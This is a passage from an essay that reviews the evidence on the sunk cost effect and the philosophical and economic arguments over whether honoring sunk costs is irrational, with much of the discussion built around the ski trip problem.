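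The results are weaker than the design. In the first half of the season, people who paid full price used about 0.8 more tickets than people in either discount group. Both differences were significant at the 5% level in one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. These tests are defensible because Arkes and Blumer had predicted the direction, but neither difference would have been significant in a standard two-tailed test. In the second half, there were no significant differences. Over the whole season, the only significant result was that people used fewer tickets later on. Neither the effect of price nor the change in that effect between the halves was significant, so the data do not establish that the effect lasted six months and then disappeared.

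Attendance also did not fall in proportion to the discount. In the first half of the season, people who paid $2 less than full price used an average of 0.79 fewer tickets than those who paid full price, but people who paid another $5 less used only 0.03 fewer than that. Over the whole season, the people who paid $8 used slightly more tickets (5.47) than the people who paid $13 (5.16). If attendance depended on the amount spent, the $13 group should have used more. With fewer than 20 people in each group, both this pattern and the main result could easily be noise.

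*Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* quotes Friedman and colleagues, who objected that Arkes and Blumer did not explain why they divided the season in half or give a significance level for the whole season. They added that they knew of no replication. The first objection is slightly unfair, because Arkes and Blumer did say that the discounts might matter more in one half than in the other, but the other criticisms are reasonable.

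Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, tested a cleaner choice with real money. Participants counted letters in blocks of Latin text, and those who did well earned a lottery with a 10% chance of paying $10. The experimenters then unexpectedly offered to swap it for one with a 20% chance of paying $10. The second lottery is better in every respect, and participants did not have to imagine preferring it. Even so, 23% of the 268 people who had earned the first lottery kept it.

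Some of them may have kept the weaker lottery because of the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more once one has it. To measure this effect, Ronayne and colleagues gave another 197 people the same lottery without any work, and 7% kept it. The endowment effect therefore accounts for about a third of the 23%, and the remaining 16 points are the estimated effect of having worked for the lottery. A 95% confidence interval for that estimate, calculated from the published percentages, runs from 10 to 22 points.

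This is close to the comparison that Experiment 1 lacked. The 7% should also include most of the people who misread the offer, so subtracting it removes some ordinary carelessness, but perhaps not all, because people who have just counted Latin letters could be more tired and less attentive than people who have not. People who scored higher on cognitive reflection were less likely to keep the weaker lottery, which would fit either explanation. The stakes were modest, since keeping the weaker lottery cost $1 on average, a quarter of the participation fee. Participants had sunk time and effort, which is further evidence against the idea that only money counts.

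Ronayne and colleagues were also more optimistic about vignettes. They tried 18, kept the eight that worked best together, and reported that a single underlying susceptibility explains how people respond to sunk costs in money, time, effort and emotion. This need not contradict the low reliability of the older vignettes, because Arkes and Blumer's questions were never selected for how well they worked together.

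Other tests with real decisions have found no sunk cost effect. Ashraf and colleagues (2010) sold a water purification solution to households in Zambia at different prices and measured how much of it they used. Roth and colleagues report that this large field experiment gave no sign that people who had paid more used more. In the ski trip problem, a ticket is worthless once the weekend is over, but a household that doesn't treat its water today can use the solution next week. The money is not yet wasted, so a fear of waste should have less influence than when there is a deadline.

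*Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* describes two African studies in which households that had paid a subsidized price for a mosquito bed net used it no more than households that had received one free. In one of the studies, the same households did honor sunk costs when answering hypothetical questions.

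## Whether honoring sunk costs is irrational

Arkes and Blumer were certain that honoring sunk costs is a mistake. They quote an executive who wanted the nuclear industry to start building new plants quietly, arguing that no one in their right mind would stop the work once a million tons of steel and concrete were in the ground. Arkes and Blumer granted that people might typically reason this way, but called the reasoning irrational "no matter how compelling it may seem". Several philosophers and economists have since defended honoring sunk costs, though most of their arguments apply poorly to the ski trip.

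### Starting the decision now

The case for calling it a fallacy rests on a principle that decision theorists call separability. If we draw a series of choices as a tree, with a branch for each option, separability requires the choice at any point to be the same as if the tree began there, with the same options and outcomes. The tree for the ski trip has two steps:

1. The skier buys the Michigan trip for $100 and the Wisconsin trip for $50.
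2. The skier discovers the clash and chooses between a weekend in Michigan and a more enjoyable weekend in Wisconsin, $150 poorer in either case.

Without the first step, in which the skier buys the tickets, the problem is about someone who has two tickets for the same weekend and expects to enjoy Wisconsin more. If that person would go to Wisconsin, the skier who bought the tickets should go there too.

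The story of the two football fans in the blizzard is a similar comparison, except that the fan who paid is also $12 poorer. Bass removes that difference in *Sunk Costs* with an example of two couples who are halfway to a resort and would rather be at home. One has paid a non-refundable $100 deposit, and the other has paid nothing but had $100 less to begin with. Under any theory in which the right choice depends only on people's money, preferences and prospects, both couples should do the same thing.

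Separability does not by itself require anyone to choose Wisconsin, since a person who would choose Michigan with or without the payments satisfies it. Doody (2020), in *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy*, uses this comparison to define honoring sunk costs. You honor sunk costs if you choose one option over another but, holding all else fixed, would have chosen the other had you not sunk the costs. A skier therefore honors sunk costs by going to Michigan only if they would have gone to Wisconsin had both tickets been free. Anyone who would pick Michigan as a free prize, as about half the students in Experiment 9 did, doesn't meet the definition.

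Whether a choice counts as honoring a sunk cost depends on what "holding all else fixed" includes. Suppose you bought an opera ticket for $100 and still want to go, but would have stayed home without it because tickets at the door cost $1,000. You are not honoring a sunk cost by going, because the fair comparison is with a version of you who has the same ticket but never paid for it. Doody admits that it is less clear whether we should also hold fixed your memory of buying the ticket, or the guilt you would feel about not using it, and much of the dispute depends on the answer.

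It is also unclear exactly where the mistake lies, because the skier who goes to Michigan need not be acting against their own preference. Someone can consistently prefer Wisconsin when the tickets are free and Michigan when the Michigan ticket cost $100.

Kauppinen, in *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, makes this point with a near copy of the ski trip. You have bought a $120 ticket to see one band, and then someone gives you a free ticket for the same night to see a band you like more. Standard decision theory requires only that your preferences be coherent. You can coherently like the second band more and still prefer seeing the first band with the ticket you bought over seeing the second and wasting that ticket.

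Kauppinen thinks using the $120 ticket is irrational, but needs an extra premise to say so. The premise, adapted from the philosopher John Broome, is that it is not rational to prefer one alternative to another unless they differ in some good or bad respect. The money is gone either way, so on Kauppinen's view using the ticket adds nothing good. The charge of irrationality therefore depends on a judgment about what is worth caring about, which defenders of honoring sunk costs can dispute.

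### Binding a future self

Robert Nozick argued in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993) that the tendency to honor sunk costs can be useful to people who know they have it. An article from the Prindle Institute (2022), an ethics center, gives an example. On Friday you want to go to a concert on Saturday, but you suspect you won't feel like it when the time comes. If you know you hate wasting tickets, you can buy one on Friday to make yourself more likely to go. You can also show the ticket to reassure a friend who doubts you will come, provided the friend knows you hate wasting tickets.

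David Ramsay Steele replied to Nozick in 1996. As Doody reports it, his objection is that Nozick gives a reason to have the disposition to honor sunk costs, but not a reason to act on it. Similarly, a hot temper might protect someone from being cheated without making it sensible to punch a particular waiter.

Even without Steele's objection, this defense hardly applies to the ski trip. The skier did not buy the Michigan ticket to guard against a temptation to go to Wisconsin. They chose the Wisconsin trip a few weeks later, and staying home is not an option. If both purchases were attempts at self-control, they now conflict, and going to Wisconsin honors one of them. A skier might worry that writing off $100 this weekend will make their next gym membership less motivating, but that worry is about the future, and going to Michigan also means writing off $50.

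### Redeeming the past

Thomas Kelly makes a more ambitious defence in *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004). He argues that what we do now can change the significance of past events, though not the events themselves. Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) quotes an example in which other people have made great sacrifices for a valuable goal, and one might prefer that their sacrifices not be in vain. Achieving the goal would redeem those sacrifices, and a reasonable person can care about that.

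Kauppinen offers a good test of this idea. Jerry, a lawyer who has recovered from addiction, can work for either of two charities. He would be equally happy and do equal good at both, but one helps young people with drug problems, and working there would turn his worst years into a source of insight. Kauppinen adds a pill that would make Jerry forget those years whichever job he chose, which removes any future regret from the comparison. It still seems reasonable for Jerry to count his past in favor of the charity that helps young people.

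*One Shouldn't Worry About Sunk Costs* (Callahan, 2013) includes Elizabeth Anderson's example of a couple who have spent their lives building up a family restaurant. They refuse to sell it to a big chain because selling would make their life story one of successful sell-outs.

Kelly's defence needs a theory of which past acts deserve redeeming, because a $100 ski ticket is very different from a life's work. Kauppinen offers part of one. He argues that a past investment is a sunk cost only if nothing you can do now or later will make a noteworthy difference to its value for you. Jerry can still make such a difference to the value of his past, so it is not really sunk. The $120 concert ticket is sunk, since going to the worse concert would not make it a noticeably better purchase.

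One could quibble with that verdict, because a ticket used for a decent evening looks like a better purchase than an unused one. In the ski trip, though, redeeming the Michigan ticket leaves the Wisconsin ticket unredeemed. On Kelly's view, going to Michigan would redeem at most $50 more of the spending, in exchange for a worse weekend. Since the money was spent to have a good weekend, Wisconsin arguably serves the purpose of both payments better.

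### Information and reputation

The economists McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that letting past spending affect a decision is often rational, because that spending carries information, affects reputation or leaves less money and time for alternatives.

A toy example illustrates the information argument. A prize worth $4 is in one of ten boxes, and opening a box costs $1. It isn't worth starting, because finding the prize would cost $5.50 on average, and being able to give up partway doesn't make it worthwhile. But if you have already opened five boxes and found nothing, the prize must be in one of the other five. Finding it will now cost $3 on average, so you should continue after spending $5, even though it wasn't worth starting.

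Past spending is uninformative, however, when the chance of success at each step is exactly constant. If you were paying $1 a roll to throw a six, for example, you would learn nothing from your past failures. McAfee and colleagues recognize this exception in a 2007 version of their paper, which *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* quotes, and consider it a rather special case.

This is sound advice about unfinished projects, and it doesn't conflict with separability, because the spending matters only for the evidence it produced. Someone who walked into the room and found five empty boxes already open should also carry on, though they have spent nothing.

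Past spending could be informative if the skier had forgotten why they booked Michigan. Baliga and Ely propose something like this in *Mnemonomics* (2011), where people use the amount they spent to recall how promising a project once looked. But the respondent in the ski trip problem knows both prices and still expects to enjoy Wisconsin more, so that expectation should already reflect anything the prices suggest about the trips. If it doesn't, the respondent who goes to Michigan is using price as evidence of quality and would also choose Michigan if they had been given the ticket for free.

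Reputation could matter more. A skier whose partner gets angry about wasted money may have an easier week after wasting $50 than after wasting $100. However, the problem doesn't mention a partner, and nobody else has to find out. Limits on money and time don't justify choosing the $100 trip either, because both trips are paid for and are on the same weekend.

### A story in which nothing went wrong

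Doody starts by asking why some sunk costs tempt us and others don't, a question mostly missing from the other defences. People feel tempted to use an opera ticket they no longer want, but nobody who has paid for fire insurance is tempted to burn their house down.

The answer uses the concept of diachronic misfortune, which you suffer when your decisions over time lead to an outcome you consider worse than one you could have reached by choosing differently. You can suffer it without making a mistake, since a sensible bet can lose.

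Suppose you bought a $100 opera ticket two weeks ago and now feel like staying home. If you stay, you are plainly worse off than if you had never bought the ticket, because you have the same evening but $100 less. If you go, only you know that you would rather have kept the money and stayed in, since your behavior fits a story in which you wanted to see the opera and saw it. Doody thinks you feel pressure to go because going hides the misfortune. You feel no such pressure if a clerk gave you the ticket by mistake in place of a $100 bill, since you made no decision to buy it that going could vindicate.

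In the raincoat case, you rent an expensive raincoat for a camping trip because rain is forecast, but the sun shines all weekend. The money you spent, by contrast, gives you no reason to wear the coat, because wearing it would not hide your misfortune. Everyone can see the weather, and hardly anyone wants to rent a raincoat for a sunny day.

Doody argues that it is reasonable to care about hiding misfortune because people depend on cooperation and choose partners who seem predictable and successful. Someone who visibly changes their mind or loses bets looks like a worse teammate, even if they were only unlucky. Over time, people have come to want a flattering story for its own sake, much as they like sweet things even when the sweetener has no calories. This may well explain the desire, but it is weaker as a justification, because people can understand why they have a desire without knowing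 whether they should act on it.

In the ski trip problem, one ticket goes unused whichever trip the person takes. Had they bought only the ticket they used, they would have had the same weekend and more money. This misfortune is plain either way, so Doody's account, taken strictly, predicts no pull towards Michigan.

One way to defend Doody's explanation is to note that the skier bought the Wisconsin ticket only minutes ago, so they could go to Michigan and never mention it. Friends who knew about the first booking would see the skier's plan work out. But Doody counts the person making the choice as part of the audience, and the skier knows about both tickets. This defense also depends on the skier having booked Michigan first, and it would work just as well if Michigan were the cheaper trip.

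The other way is to say that people want to shrink a misfortune when they can't hide it. Wasting $50 looks less careless than wasting $100. Doody does not argue this, but it fits the motive, and it comes close to the wish not to appear wasteful. A related mathematical theory shows what it would take. In Eyster, Li and Ridout (2021), *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization*, people adjust their tastes or beliefs to justify what they have already done. A person picks an action and a story about their own preferences to maximize

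(1 − γ) × (real value of the outcome) − γ × (regret according to the story)

Here γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on self-justification, and regret is how much better the person could have done in hindsight if the story were true. In their version of the snowstorm example, Bob pays $100 for a ticket to a game that he values at $180, and the drive through the storm is as bad for him as losing $200. He ends up at −$100 if he stays home and −$120 if he goes. But if he goes and convinces himself that the game is worth $300, he has nothing to regret, so he will go if γ is above 1/6.

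Eyster and colleagues do not discuss the ski trip, but we can put its numbers into the formula. If the skier goes to Michigan and decides that it is worth at least $100 and at least $50 more than Wisconsin, the best plan in hindsight was to buy only the Michigan ticket. The regret is then $50. If the skier goes to Wisconsin, no story brings the regret below the $100 they spent on Michigan. They will choose Michigan when

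(1 − γ) × (u(Wisconsin) − u(Michigan)) < 50γ

With γ at one half, the skier gives up as much as $50 worth of extra enjoyment, but only if they can convince themselves that Michigan is the better trip. If Wisconsin is more fun in every story they find credible, going to Michigan also leaves at least $100 of regret, so they go to Wisconsin. The prediction therefore depends on how firmly respondents hold the preference that the problem assigns to them.

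Some evidence suggests that self-justification matters. Eyster and colleagues cite a 2021 laboratory experiment by Martens and Orzen, in which sunk costs had a much larger effect on people who were responsible for the original investment. They also cite Guenzel's study of corporate takeovers. Companies were less willing to sell a business when its price had unexpectedly risen after they agreed to buy it, but this effect was much weaker if the chief executive behind the deal had left. Both studies concern investment decisions in which the people responsible stood to lose face. They show why people honor sunk costs but not that they should, since Bob still ends up $20 worse off by his own original standards.

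### The charge of changing the subject

An economist can accept nearly all of this and still keep the rule. If wasting the Michigan ticket would cause guilt, an argument at home or a worse life story, then the two trips have different consequences. Someone who considers those consequences is looking forward, as the rule requires. Doody illustrates the objection with opera tickets that explode if nobody uses them. It would be rational to go to the opera after buying one, but because of the explosion, not the $100. Kelly accepts this treatment of guilt. According to Kauppinen, he argues that a person who uses a ticket to avoid feeling terrible later is not honoring a sunk cost.

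The full title of Callahan's post suggests a problem with this reply by asking whether we *shouldn't* worry about sunk costs or *can't*. If every feeling about past spending counts as a future cost, almost nobody breaks the rule and there is little point in teaching it.

Bass finds a similar problem with promises. Suppose you promised to collect a neighbor's mail, then fell ill, and after weighing the effort against the neighbor's annoyance you are exactly indifferent. The promise should surely decide the matter, but it is a past event, so the argument against sunk costs seems to rule it out too. If we count being a promise-keeper as an asset that you would lose by breaking your word, someone could count being a person who honors sunk costs as an asset in the same way. Bass concludes that the standard theory of rational choice is incomplete. That seems right, but it does little to justify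 going to Michigan, because nobody has a claim on the skier like the one your promise gives the neighbor.

Doody has two answers to the charge of changing the subject. The first is that the spending and the motive are much more tightly linked than in the exploding ticket case. We can easily imagine a ticket that doesn't explode, but Doody says it is impossible to imagine sinking money into an opera ticket and skipping the opera without revealing a misfortune. This is too strong as a general claim, since the customer who got a ticket instead of change seems able to skip the opera without revealing one. It is more plausible for tickets that people bought on purpose.

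The other answer, which follows Kelly, is a dilemma. Defined narrowly, honoring sunk costs means acting only because of past spending, with no concern about waste, reputation or one's life story. That may be irrational, but Doody doubts that anyone does it. Defined broadly enough to cover the familiar examples, it is common but not irrational. A fallacy has to be both irrational and common, so there is no sunk cost fallacy on either definition.

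The dilemma leaves out the simpler possibility that people get the sums wrong. A respondent may count only the unused ticket and conclude that going to Michigan saves $50. This person wants to save money and is mistaken about how to do it, which is a fallacy in the ordinary sense and not an unusual desire that we need to respect. The effect seems to shrink when someone spells out the costs of continuing. Doody's explanation is that no flattering story is then available, but the effect would also shrink if clear figures helped people notice a mistake.

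Doody concedes that honoring sunk costs is irrational for the reader business textbooks assume, who wants to make money. In another paper, Doody derives the apparent relevance of the past from a requirement to choose what is best from now on, given everything you now care about. That requirement is very close to the economist's rule. The remaining disagreement is over what people may reasonably care about, and whether "honoring sunk costs" is a good name for caring about it.

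### Whether "enjoy more" means "better"

The ski trip problem stipulates that the respondent expects to enjoy Wisconsin more, but not that Wisconsin is better all things considered. For most people, enjoyment is nearly the whole point of a ski weekend, so the inference from one to the other is small, but a respondent who hates waste may not make it.

Recent work on incomplete preferences offers another argument that honoring sunk costs can be rational. IESE Business School's *No, honoring sunk costs is not always irrational* (2025) reports on *Choices without preferences*, a paper in which Shlomi Sher, Johannes Müller-Trede and Craig McKenzie suggest that people sometimes have no settled preference between two options, and that after choosing one it can be rational to stick with it for consistency. The article's examples include John le Carré's third novel and Apple's path from the failed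 Lisa to the Macintosh. These are stories of perseverance that happened to end well, so they are weak evidence that perseverance is usually wise.

A respondent might be unable to weigh a bit more fun against a bit more waste, and so have no overall ranking of the trips. Sticking with the first booking, Michigan, would then be a reasonable way to decide. In the original wording, the more expensive trip is also the earlier one, so reversing the order of the purchases would help distinguish sticking to a plan from honoring the $100 already spent. The defence is still weak, because buying the Wisconsin ticket was also a choice, and a more recent one.

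Whether a respondent who chose Michigan made a mistake depends on how they would answer follow-up questions. We could ask which trip they would take if both tickets had been gifts. Those who still chose Michigan would not be honoring a sunk cost. We could then remind the others that the $150 is gone whichever trip they take. Anyone who then switched to Wisconsin would be admitting an error by their own standards.

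Some people understand the arithmetic, agree that Wisconsin would be more fun, and would still rather use the $100 ticket. Their choice violates separability only if using a ticket they paid for is no different from using one they were given. They think it is different, and arithmetic can't show that they are wrong. Using the more expensive ticket does them no obvious good, especially when they must throw away the other one to do it, but that is a criticism of their priorities, not their logic.
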